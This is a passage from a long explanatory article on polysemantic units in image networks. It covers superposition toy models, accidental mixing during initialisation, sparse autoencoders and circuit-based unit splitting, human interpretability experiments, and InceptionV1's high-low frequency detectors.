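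These units show that responding to dissimilar pictures is not enough to make a unit polysemantic. But a hidden theme is less plausible for 4e:55. CLIP learned from captions, which can connect a drawing, a photograph and a word. InceptionV1 learned to sort photographs into categories, and it is hard to think of a theme that would connect cats with cars.

### A car detector that spreads into dog detectors

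Olah and colleagues' main evidence about the cause of mixing came from another part of InceptionV1. One unit in layer 4c detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its field of view with windows at the top. The weights into the next layer spread this car signal over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than passing it to another car detector.

The network already had a clean car detector before it mixed the car signal with others, so these polysemantic units can't have arisen from an inability to separate cars from other things. Olah and colleagues proposed that sharing units leaves more of them free for important features. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, a later layer can still distinguish them.

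A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other. If the directions only have to be *nearly* at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of units. A layer could therefore represent many more features than it has units, with small errors when one feature slightly activates the direction of another.

The circuit shows that mixing happened, but the explanation for it was a conjecture. Olah and colleagues did not test whether a wider network would represent cars and dogs in separate units. The car signal's presence in dog detectors may also matter less than it seems. InceptionV1 has many units for distinguishing about a hundred breeds of dog, so a feature spread over units at random would often end up in some of them.

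### The toy model

Testing the explanation would require knowing which features would be useful for a network to represent, and nobody has such a list for InceptionV1. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues instead built a toy model with features they had invented. The model is a very small network that must compress a list of n numbers into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct the original list.

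Each number in the list x is the strength of one feature. It is 0 with probability S, called the *sparsity*, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

where h is the compressed version, with m numbers, and x′ is the reconstruction. Each column of the table of weights W is the direction that the network gives to one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of those directions. The network then adds a bias b to each result before applying the ReLU, so a negative bias erases small values.

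Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where I_i is the *importance* of feature i. In a network that sorts dogs by breed, for example, a floppy ear would have high importance because getting it wrong would cause many mistakes.

#### Two features on one unit

In the smallest case, the network has to store two features in a single number. Suppose the features are a hooked beak and a wire fence, with weights of 1 and −1 and no bias. The compressed number is then h = beak − fence. The reconstruction is ReLU(h) for the beak and ReLU(−h) for the fence:

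| Beak | Fence | h | Reconstructed beak | Reconstructed fence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Either feature comes back perfectly when it is alone. When both are on, they cancel out and the network loses both.

How much this matters depends on how often both are on. Suppose each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other. Both are on with probability p², so the average error is 2p². The alternative is to store the beak alone and always output 0 for the fence. That is wrong whenever the fence is on, so its average error is p. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, compare the two:

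| Chance that a feature is on | Error if the network ignores the fence | Error if both share the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

When features become ten times rarer, the error from ignoring one falls tenfold, and the error from sharing falls a hundredfold.

The comparison slightly favours sharing, because a network that leaves out the fence could reduce its error to p − p² by always outputting the fence's average value, p. Sharing would then have the lower error only if each feature is on less than a third of the time. On the other hand, features in the toy model vary in strength, and when both are on, the network still partly recovers the stronger one. The average error from sharing is then p²/3, compared with p/3 for always outputting 0 for one of them. In every version, sharing has the lower error when features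 are rare enough.

The ReLU is essential because without it, a beak on its own would produce a reconstruction of 1 for the beak and −1 for the fence. The average error would then be 2p, twice the error from ignoring the fence. Shi and colleagues show that no linear formula applied to h can recover more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are.

#### Sparsity and importance

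Importance affects the choice too. Suppose the beak has importance 1 and the fence has a lower importance v. Ignoring the fence now costs vp, while sharing costs (1 + v)p², because a clash loses the beak as well. Sharing is better if

$$p < \frac{v}{1+v}$$

If the fence is a tenth as important as the beak, sharing helps only when each feature is active less than about 9% of the time. At higher rates, the network performs better if it represents only the beak.

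Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. The second feature ranged from a tenth as important as the first to ten times as important. Each network either left the second feature out, represented both features with the same unit, or dropped the first and used the unit only for the second. The outcome changed abruptly as sparsity and importance varied, roughly at the boundaries the team had calculated.

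In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind reported another outcome, in which both weights are about 0.7. A beak alone and a fence alone give the same h, so the network can't distinguish them and reconstructs each at half strength. But when both are present, it reconstructs both correctly. This outcome occurs when both features are common and important. Unit A is closer to this case than to the one with weights of 1 and −1, because a beak and a fence activate it equally.

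#### Pentagons and pairs

With more features, the directions form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of different importance and two numbers to store them in. When the features were always on, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and didn't store the rest. When each feature was off 80% of the time, the four most important ones formed two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, the network stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

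In a larger model, they squeezed 400 equally important features into 30 numbers and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here W_i is the direction of feature i, and Ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length 1. The sum measures how much all the features overlap with that direction, including feature i itself. The values clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a shape:

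| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Fraction of a dimension for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The triangle works much like the opposite pair. Its directions are 120 degrees apart, so when one feature is on with strength 1, the other two get readings of −1/2, which the ReLU removes. If all three are on equally, they add up to zero and the network can't recover any of them. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are only 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 produces a reading of about 0.31 for each neighbour. The ReLU doesn't remove positive numbers, so the network learns a negative bias to cancel them and lengthens its directions to make up for the signal the bias removes.

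Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were partly specific to their model. Their findings on features that are not independent may matter more for image networks. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, where they interfere least. This fits the idea that a network would pair cats with cars rather than with whiskers.

In the toy model, two features, a and b, that always occurred together tended to get directions at right angles. When the network had room for only one direction, it merged them into (a + b)/√2. Suppose brown streaks and a curved flank nearly always occur together on sparrows. A network short of space might store their combination, which would behave rather like unit E. A shortage of space in the toy model can therefore produce either a direction that mixes unrelated features or a consistent combination that has no name.

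#### Mixed units

The model so far shows overlapping directions rather than polysemantic units, because the compressed layer has no ReLU and its individual units therefore have no special meaning. The trick with weights of 1 and −1 also needs negative activations, which a ReLU would remove.

Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the compressed layer. They trained networks with ten features and five units, a thousand times at each level of sparsity, and kept the best result:

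| How often each feature was on | What the five units represented |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | One feature each |
| 20% to 50% | Three had one feature each, and two shared three features |
| 15% | Two had one feature each, and three shared five features |
| 12% | One had a single feature, and four shared six features |
| 5% to 8% | All five shared eight features |
| 4% or less | Each feature had its own pair of units |

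Clean and mixed units could thus form in the same layer, and the mixed ones became more common as the features became rarer.

This network only copies its input, while a layer in an image network has to compute something new. In a further test, 40 units had to compute the absolute values of 100 features (their values without any minus signs). The obvious method needs two units per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 units could handle only 20 features. When features were on 30% of the time or more, every unit worked on a single feature. When they were on only 0.1% of the time, all the units were highly polysemantic, so the network had learned to compute with shared units as well as store features in them.

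### Other causes of mixed units

A month after the toy model appeared, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked how a network should divide its limited number of units among features. Like Elhage and colleagues, they measured the fraction of a dimension given to each feature, which they called the feature's *capacity*. The capacities of all the features can't add up to more than the number of units.

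Their model has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of many features with too few units. The weight v_i is the importance of feature i. The best division gives it a capacity of

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. The number λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to the number of units. The *kurtosis* k measures how much a feature's variation comes from rare, extreme values, and the formula applies when k is above 3, its value for a normal bell curve.

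When k is 5, the formula becomes 2v_i/λ − 1. If the network has two units for four features with importances of 1.2, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.4, then λ = 1 gives capacities of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which add up to the required 2. The most important feature gets a whole dimension, the middle two share one, and the last is not represented.

When k is 3 or less, features never share. For a feature that is usually 0 and otherwise a fixed amount above or below 0, k is 1/p, so sharing becomes possible once the feature is on less than a third of the time. Scherlis and colleagues therefore agree with Elhage and colleagues about the roles of sparsity and importance. But the Scherlis model did not produce pentagons or other small shapes, which supports the suspicion that these shapes depend on the details of the network.

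If this account is right, mixed units will mostly contain features of moderate importance. Unit E's streaks help to distinguish only two sparrows, so in a real bird network the streak feature might well share units with another feature. It would then be both mixed and unnamed.

#### Accidents of initialisation

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) showed that units can become mixed even when there are enough for every feature. Training starts from random weights, so one unit will by chance respond slightly more to a given feature than the others do, and training strengthens that response. If there is also a penalty on activations that favors using fewer units, that unit tends to become the only one that represents the feature. Sometimes the same unit starts with the strongest response to two unrelated features, and it may end up representing both.

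With n features and m units, the chance that a given pair of features has the same leading unit is 1/m, and there are about n²/2 pairs. In about half of these collisions, the two weights have opposite signs, as in the beak-and-fence example. The features then don't disturb each other when they occur separately, and the mixture survives. The expected number of mixed units is therefore about

$$\frac{n^2}{2} \times \frac{1}{m} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

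With 256 features and 256 units, the formula gives an expected 64 accidental mixtures. With 4,096 units it still gives 4, even though there are 16 units for every feature. Experiments over this range agreed well with the formula. Widening the network therefore reduces accidental mixtures, but the expected number falls below one only with more than 16,000 units.

The result may depend on the training data, in which only one feature was ever on at a time. Features could therefore share a unit without harming performance, so training did not separate them. Cats and cars sometimes appear in the same photograph, which might be enough for training to separate them. But most unrelated features seldom occur together, so some accidental mixtures could well survive in a real network. Lecomte et al. also found that noise in the units' activations can produce such mixtures.

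#### Polysemantic units without a shortage

The 2024 essay with the example of a network that multiplies x and y lists three ways to get polysemantic units without superposition. The simplest is rotation, in which the network has no more features than units and the features' directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the units. Units B, C and D in the imaginary bird network mixed three features in this general way, without any shortage of units, and the rotated lamp and dog units were also mixed this way. A ReLU tends to make features line up with units, but this effect is weak when features are rare, and noise or other pressures in training may outweigh it.

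Features may also not be directions at all. If a feature is a direction, doubling all the activations in a layer should strengthen the feature without changing what it represents. *Polytope Lens* found that scaling the activations of one layer in InceptionV1 changed their meaning for later layers. This suggests that directions do not fully describe what networks represent, though according to the essay they describe much of it well.

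The last possibility is a code with no meaningful parts. Four units that can each be on or off have 16 possible patterns, enough to give each of 16 objects its own. Each unit would then be on for eight of the objects, which might have nothing else in common. A network that had to memorise many arbitrary examples might use a code like this, but the versions known from theory need such extreme weights that ordinary training probably wouldn't find them.

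The essay gives no confirmed example of any of these in a real network, and its author thinks superposition probably causes a substantial part of the mixing. A unit can also seem mixed because it tracks one quantity that the observer doesn't recognise, as in the entropy example.

### From invented features to image networks

"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) showed that ordinary training can lead a small network to represent more features than it has units, and that this reduces the network's error when the features are rare. Before then, this had been only a plausible idea. Three outside groups reproduced the basic results.

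The toy model doesn't show whether InceptionV1 does the same, but Elhage and colleagues point out that InceptionV1, like their model, often has clean and mixed units in the same layer. Its later layers also have a larger share of mixed units. The toy model would explain this if features in later layers are rarer, which seems likely because far fewer positions in a picture contain a floppy ear than an edge.

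But later layers probably also respond to more complicated things, which are harder to put into words. People call a unit polysemantic when they can't find anything in common among the pictures that activate it. If later layers contained more unnamed features, people would count more units there as polysemantic, even without superposition.

The toy model can't settle this, because the researchers wrote the list of features themselves. They could look at a unit's weights and count the features in it. With 4e:55, someone has to decide from pictures whether cat faces and car fronts are two features or two examples of one. Elhage and colleagues also did not know how common or important the features in real networks are, and both affect whether sharing a unit is worthwhile.

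Better evidence for superposition would be accurately recovering more features from a layer of InceptionV1 than the layer has units. Mixed units alone are not enough, because rotation and accidents of initialisation also produce them. According to Shi and colleagues, as of September 2026 nobody had measured how much each rival cause contributes to mixed units in a trained network.

Superposition might also help to explain adversarial examples. If directions overlap, an attacker can change many features slightly, and the small disturbances to the same reading can add up to a large one. When Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks in this way, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Ilyas and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which the small changes carry patterns that do predict the category. Both explanations could be true, and Elhage and colleagues hesitated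 to say how much superposition contributes in practice. Shi and colleagues conclude from later experiments that superposition can cause such vulnerability in controlled settings, but that its role in ordinary deep networks is unresolved.

The superposition explanation can be tested on 4e:55. If the network stores cat faces and car fronts as separate features, one direction in the layer should respond only to cat faces and another only to car fronts. In 2023, researchers began searching for such directions with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list.

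## 2023 to 2025: splitting mixed units, and asking people whether the parts are clearer

Finding separate directions for cat faces and car fronts is hard because a layer has infinitely many directions, and most of them probably mean nothing in particular. A sparse autoencoder searches for the meaningful ones without labels. Like the superposition explanation, it assumes that a picture contains only a few of the many features a network can represent.

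### How a sparse autoencoder splits a layer

The autoencoder receives x, the list of a layer's activations at one position in a picture. Its *encoder* turns x into a longer list of numbers, f, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(Wx + c)$$

Its *decoder* has a direction d_i for each entry on the list. It rebuilds the original activations, as closely as it can, by multiplying each direction by its entry and adding up the results:

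$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Training adjusts the directions together with W, c and b. If every direction has length 1, a common form of the loss is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second, the sparsity term, penalises the total size of the entries, and λ sets how heavily. Without the sparsity term, an autoencoder with such a long list could copy its input. Some versions replace this term by keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries.

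In the imaginary bird network, a red throat gives units B and C an activation of 4 each. The autoencoder could represent this using one direction for each unit, with two entries of 4 that total 8. It could also use a single direction that points equally along B and C, with one entry of 4√2, or about 5.7. Both versions rebuild the activations perfectly, but the single direction has a smaller penalty. The same holds for the webbed foot and the eye-ring, so the autoencoder would tend to recover three clean features from three mixed units.

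The autoencoder could not split unit A, however. A hooked beak and a wire fence each produce an activation of 5 in unit A and 0 in every other unit, so the encoder receives the same input for both. An autoencoder can separate two features only if they produce different activations somewhere in the layer.

After training, researchers study each entry as they would a unit, and use d_i to see which units the entry draws on. They can also split a unit into parts by listing the directions that contribute most to it.

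### The missing curve detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to five early layers of the network, replacing the units in each layer with two to eight times as many directions. Most positions in a photograph, such as plain background, produce only small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often. Gorton also looked at pictures from ten activation levels for each direction, to avoid being misled by the strongest examples.

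Curve detectors make a good test because Cammarata and colleagues had already described them in detail. The known set has no unit for some angles. Gorton found directions that closely matched the known units and others that covered several of the missing angles. Gorton confirmed what the new directions respond to by using drawn curves of known angle and radius, the same kind of test that Cammarata's team had used. The network had already been detecting curves at these angles with combinations of units.

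The autoencoders also split several units that had been hard to describe:

| Unit | Earlier description | Main parts |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d1:44 | None; researchers could not categorise it | Brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast, complex striped patterns |
| 3b:376 | Boundaries, preferably with fur on one side | A general boundary detector and one for fur, both at the same angle |
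| 3b:359 | Curves at two very different angles | Two single-curve detectors and a double-curve detector |

The parts of 3b:376 are more closely related than cats and cars are. A unit that responds to boundaries, and more strongly to furry ones, could just as well have a single function. An autoencoder can split a unit like this even if the unit was not polysemantic.

Gorton suspected that the double-curve detector left over from 3b:359 came from a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ rose, the double-curve part weakened and the two single-curve parts grew. This fits the idea that two curve detectors share the unit. But the answer depends on λ, which the researcher chooses, and nothing in the network determines which value is right.

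Gorton calls the paper a very early report and gives examples rather than counts, so the paper does not show what share of mixed units an autoencoder can split. Gorton also studied only layers well before the one containing 4e:55. In two of those layers, Gorton trained on only one *branch*, a group of units that look at patches of the same size. Later experiments on whole layers showed that many features spread over several branches, so the autoencoders trained on a single branch must have missed some.

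### Splitting a unit by what feeds into it

Two other methods look at the layer below instead of training a second network on the layer itself. In 2024, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE*, proposed sorting a unit's strongest example images by the circuit that made the unit fire. For each picture, they estimate how much each unit i in the layer below contributed to the activation of unit k:

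$$R_i = A_i \, \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

A_i is the activation of unit i, and the derivative measures how much A_k would change with a small change in A_i. If unit i has an activation of 3 and feeds into an active unit k with a weight of 0.5, it contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to unit k.

The team did this for the 100 pictures that activate a unit most. They then grouped pictures with similar contributions using k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups. Each group becomes a "virtual" unit. This could split unit A if different units in the layer below respond to beaks and fences.

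In the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, the method separated pictures of lipstick from pictures of wild boar, both of which had activated the same unit. It split another unit into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings. The second split is less convincing because "white spots" describes both groups. K-means always returns two groups when set to find two, even for a unit that responds to only one concept.

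Dreyer and colleagues evaluated the groups by using CLIP to measure how similar the pictures within a group were and how much the groups differed from each other. By this measure, sorting by circuit worked better than sorting by the whole layer's activations. For example, when a unit responds to vegetation on the horizon, the layer's activations also reflect whatever else is in the picture, such as a boat or an airplane. The contributions used to sort by circuit mostly reflect what made the unit fire. No people judged the groups, and the team names human feedback as a next step.

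Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, changed the network itself. For each ResNet-50 channel that matters for at least two ImageNet categories, they averaged the contributions from the layer below separately for each category. They counted the channel as polysemantic if the two lists of average contributions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same proportions. Channel 1660, which matters for digital clocks and cauliflowers, scored 0.47.

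To split it, they sorted the channel's incoming connections. Let p be the input that matters mainly for clocks, q the input that matters mainly for cauliflowers, and s the rest. The original channel computes p + q + s. The team replaced it with a clock channel, a cauliflower channel and a correction for counting s twice:

$$(p + s) + (q + s) - s = p + q + s$$

The network's output therefore stays the same, whereas a sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations it replaces. Across all the channels the team split, each new channel averaged 114% or 125% of the original activation for pictures of its own category and −9% or −21% for pictures of the other. Computed pictures for channel 1660 also looked cleaner after the split, although faint cauliflower patterns remained in the one for clocks.

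The evidence that the parts are real comes from the low similarity and from how selectively the new channels respond. The unchanged output is not evidence, because the sum would be the same however one divided the connections. The method depends on category labels, so it would miss a channel that mixes two features found in the same category.

Comparing inputs can identify a unit as having a single function even when nobody has a word for what it detects. If unit E detects brown streaks along a curve, much the same units in the layer below should drive it for a sparrow's flank and for bent reeds, so the similarity would be high. But sorting by circuit might also split a unit that has a single function, such as InceptionV1's dog-head unit, which gets its input from separate sets of left-facing and right-facing detectors.

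### A score for how mixed a unit is

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure mixing with one number. They took the 50 image patches that activate a unit most, described each with CLIP, and sorted them into two to five groups. The index multiplies three scores:

$$\text{PSI} = \hat{S} \cdot \hat{Q} \cdot \hat{D}$$

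Ŝ measures how well separated the groups are, Q̂ measures how closely they match the pictures' category labels, and D̂ measures how clearly CLIP scores one text description for each group above the next best. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 is the level expected by chance.

Gupta and Kumar compared two stages of a ResNet-50 and found much higher scores in the later one. The median unit in the later stage scored higher than three quarters of the units in the earlier stage. High-scoring units responded to things like fur and latticework in the earlier stage, and to dog faces and car wheels in the later one.

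This agrees with the observation that InceptionV1's later layers have a larger share of mixed units, but the index may exaggerate the difference. Two of its three scores are higher for groups that match category labels or have clear names. Later layers are closer to the network's final answer, which is a category label, so their groups may do better on both scores for that reason alone. A unit that mixed two unnamed features would score low, even if the features were unrelated.

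The measurement has problems too. The baseline for Ŝ comes from randomly rotating the points that represent the patches, but a rotation leaves every distance between them unchanged, so it cannot break up the groups. The rankings are also unstable. With 40 patches instead of 50, the ranking of units correlated only about 0.42 with the original, and with a different text encoder the correlation for the naming score was 0.21.

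Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring units by pasting patches into pictures. Replacing the most activating patch with another from the same group raised the activation, while replacing it with one from the unit's other group lowered it. They take this to confirm that the groups are real, but the result is odd because a polysemantic unit ought to respond to patches from both groups.

### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

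All of these methods produce parts that look clearer to the researchers or score as clearer with CLIP. Zimmermann and other researchers have tested readability on people who had no stake in the result.

In the standard task, a participant sees nine pictures that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. Two new pictures appear between them, and the participant has to pick the one that also activates the unit strongly. Guessing is right half the time. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel gave this task to more than 1,900 people in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), using 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million pictures instead of about one million.

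People were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the larger or newer networks was easier to read than InceptionV1, and the two newest designs scored slightly lower. Real photographs helped people more than computed pictures did in all the networks tested with both.

The 80% came from the easiest version of the task, in which one of the two new pictures was among the most activating in the whole collection and the other was among the least. For two networks, the team repeated the test with less extreme pictures. Accuracy fell sharply even when the strong picture came from the 99th percentile of activation, and it fell almost to chance when the guide was a set of computed pictures. So people can often recognise what activates a unit most without understanding how it behaves in general.

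In most of the networks, a unit's depth had little to do with how readable it was. That does not fit easily with the jump in Gupta and Kumar's index, but the task is also poor at detecting mixed units. If four of the nine pictures show cats and five show cars, someone can get the answer right by choosing a cat.

#### Single units against combinations

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues asked whether directions are easier to interpret than units. Instead of recruiting participants, they used a measure of how alike two pictures look as a stand-in for human judgement. When checked against Zimmermann's data, its agreement with people reached 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure worked best in early layers, so the team studied only an early layer of a ResNet-50.

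They scored each direction by how similar the five pictures that activated it most were. Directions found with k-means scored higher than single units and directions from a sparse autoencoder. The k-means score was −0.0159, against −0.0188 at best for the autoencoder, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. They then added the activations of two units at a time. Most pairs were harder to interpret than the clearer of the two units, but a fair number were easier. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, later developed another automated score that correlates well with the human results.

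Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested the comparison with people in *Local vs Distributed Representations*. Their first version reported three experiments on ResNet-50 with 560 participants. A revised version, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), has 481 participants and uses VGG-16 for the third experiment.

The team started with about 80 units per network. For each unit, they took the 300 most activating pictures and used non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique that Kondapaneni and colleagues applied to heat maps, to describe the layer's activations with ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest, and compared it with the original unit in the two-picture task:

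| Experiment | Network | Single units | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II, with matched categories | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III, with matched categories | VGG-16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

If all the strong pictures show fish and all the weak ones show monkeys, a participant can reject the new picture of a monkey without knowing what the unit detects. To reduce this problem, the team matched the pictures in experiments II and III, choosing weak ones from the same or related categories as the strong ones. They say this only partly solved it.

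Combinations kept their advantage in all three experiments. In both networks, they also became easier to read in deeper layers, while single units showed no significant trend. But the team tested only one of the ten directions for each unit. A unit may have one clear part and nine obscure ones, and this design would record only the clear one.

How networks compare also depends on whether people judge single units or combinations of units. ResNet-50 was significantly more readable than VGG-16 when people judged combinations, but not when they judged single units. So a ranking based on single units, like Zimmermann's, might change if people judged combinations instead.

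#### Pointing and describing

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can do the two-picture task by elimination. They replaced the nine strong pictures with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it detects. Guessing would give a score of 50%, but people got 60.0% right for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, a newer design. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported about 83% and 80% for these two networks. The transformer's reported score is further above its new baseline than the ResNet-50's.

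The team then replaced the task. Participants saw nine pictures that activate a feature, with heat maps and a computed picture, and either clicked where the feature would appear in a new photograph or described it in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. Two had learned from category labels, and the other four were foundation models, which learn from captions or from pictures alone and serve as a base for many tasks. The analysis covers 377 people.

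| Network | Training | Clicks (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the label-trained network of the same size, on both clicks and agreement. Better performance on other tasks did not predict that a network would be easier to understand. Networks whose features respond in small, well-defined areas tended to score higher, though six networks is a small sample for a correlation. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link of this kind among single units.

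People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what they were, so a feature can seem obvious to someone who has misread it. The two tasks could also reveal a feature that people can locate reliably but can't describe, and unit E might be one.

### Clearer to people, but used by the network?

A part can be easy to interpret even if the network does not use it. Suppose that sorting by circuit splits unit A into a clear beak part and a clear fence part. A beak and a fence still each produce an activation of 5 in unit A and 0 in the layer's other units, so later layers receive the same input for both. The split correctly describes what makes the unit fire, but later layers cannot use the distinction.

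Colin's team tested whether their combinations matter to the network by switching each one off for the 300 pictures that activated it most and measuring how far the network's score for its answer fell. The 2024 version concluded that networks rely significantly more on the combinations than on single units. In the revised version, the difference was not significant for ResNet-50 (p = 0.36) and was significant but small for VGG-16. In experiment II, people interpreted ResNet-50's combinations almost nine percentage points more accurately than its units, but the network relied on the two about equally.

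As with the supposed wing neuron, the ablation shows that a direction affects the answer, but not that people have described it correctly.

Klindt's team repeated their comparison on untrained networks, and directions were again easier to read than single units. An untrained network has learned nothing, so some of the extra clarity must come from the pictures and the search method. K-means groups pictures that produce similar activations, and pictures with similar colours probably do so even when the weights are random. In the trained network, the advantage of directions over single units was also largest for colour. A fair test of a splitting method should therefore subtract what the method finds in an untrained copy of the network.

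### Objections to sparse autoencoders

The same doubts apply to sparse autoencoders, along with some specific to them. Hesse and colleagues object that an autoencoder only approximates the original network. A larger λ makes the list of active directions shorter but the rebuilt activations less accurate, and the missing part may contain something the network needs. Researchers can test for this by feeding the rebuilt activations back into the network and checking how much its outputs change. If they change little, that shows the directions together preserve what the network needs, but not that each one is a feature.

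The results can also vary between runs, because training starts from random weights and different lists of directions can rebuild the activations about equally well. The sparsity term doesn't always favor one list over another. For example, it is the same for one entry of 4 as for two entries of 2 that share a direction. One run might produce a single direction for streaks, and another might produce separate directions for streaks on birds and streaks on reeds. The loss alone may not show which is closer to what the network does.

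One reply is to trust only the directions that reappear across training runs. The 2026 study of six transformers includes a check of how stable its autoencoders are from run to run. A direction that reappears is not an accident of a single run, but it could still come from a bias in the method, which would affect every run. Gorton's curve detectors have better support because they complete a family of units that researchers already knew and respond to drawn curves as predicted.

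Simple methods have also beaten sparse autoencoders in direct comparisons. K-means beat them in Klindt's study, although that test used one early layer and a score based on five pictures per direction. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark that tested how well methods could steer a language model's output towards a chosen concept. In response, a later paper argued that sparse autoencoders can outperform such baselines.

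Defenders also point out that the method is not mainly for steering towards a chosen concept. Many of the simpler alternatives need someone to name the concept and collect examples of it first. A sparse autoencoder needs neither, so it could find unit E's streaks even if nobody had thought to look for them. But its list has a fixed length, so a feature missing from the list may still be in the network. Even when the list contains a direction like unit E, a person has to recognise that its pictures belong together.

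## 2021 to 2026: consistent features for which people have no word

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) shows that one unit in InceptionV1 has a single function, finding places where fine detail meets a smooth or blurred area. The unit fires for a hummingbird's head, a microphone, the pointing stick of a laptop and the text of a watermark, so someone going by the objects alone might well call it polysemantic. Layer 3a of the network has 15 such units.

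### Fine detail on one side, blur on the other

"Frequency" here means how rapidly brightness changes across a picture, so it is high in small feathers and low in an out-of-focus hedge behind them. The team computed several deliberately varied pictures for one unit, and all of them showed the contrast between fine and coarse detail. They also drew artificial patterns, varying the angle of the border and the difference in frequency. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the family covered the full circle. The drawn patterns contain no hummingbirds or microphones, so they are better evidence of a single function than the photographs.

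The wiring supports the same description. Most of the strongest connections from the layer below come from two groups of units, one that responds to fine texture in general and one that responds to smooth areas. All the detectors draw on the same two groups and differ mainly in where they look for each. With weights simplified to 1 and −1, a detector for fine detail on the left computes

$$a = \text{ReLU}(F_{\text{left}} - F_{\text{right}} + S_{\text{right}} - S_{\text{left}})$$

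where F is the response to fine texture and S the response to smoothness. If each response is either 0 or 1, the results are:

| Picture | F left | F right | S left | S right | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers on the left, blur on the right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Blur on the left, feathers on the right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Feathers everywhere | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blur everywhere | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

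The next layer uses these units mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 units in that layer that use them most, eight detect boundaries of some sort, and these often respond similarly whichever side has the fine detail. Gorton's autoencoder split one boundary detector that uses them, 3b:376, into a general boundary detector and one for fur. Fur is fine detail, so the unit's preference for fur on one side may come partly from the high-low frequency detectors. If so, fur would be one more sign of a boundary, and 3b:376 would have the single function of detecting boundaries.

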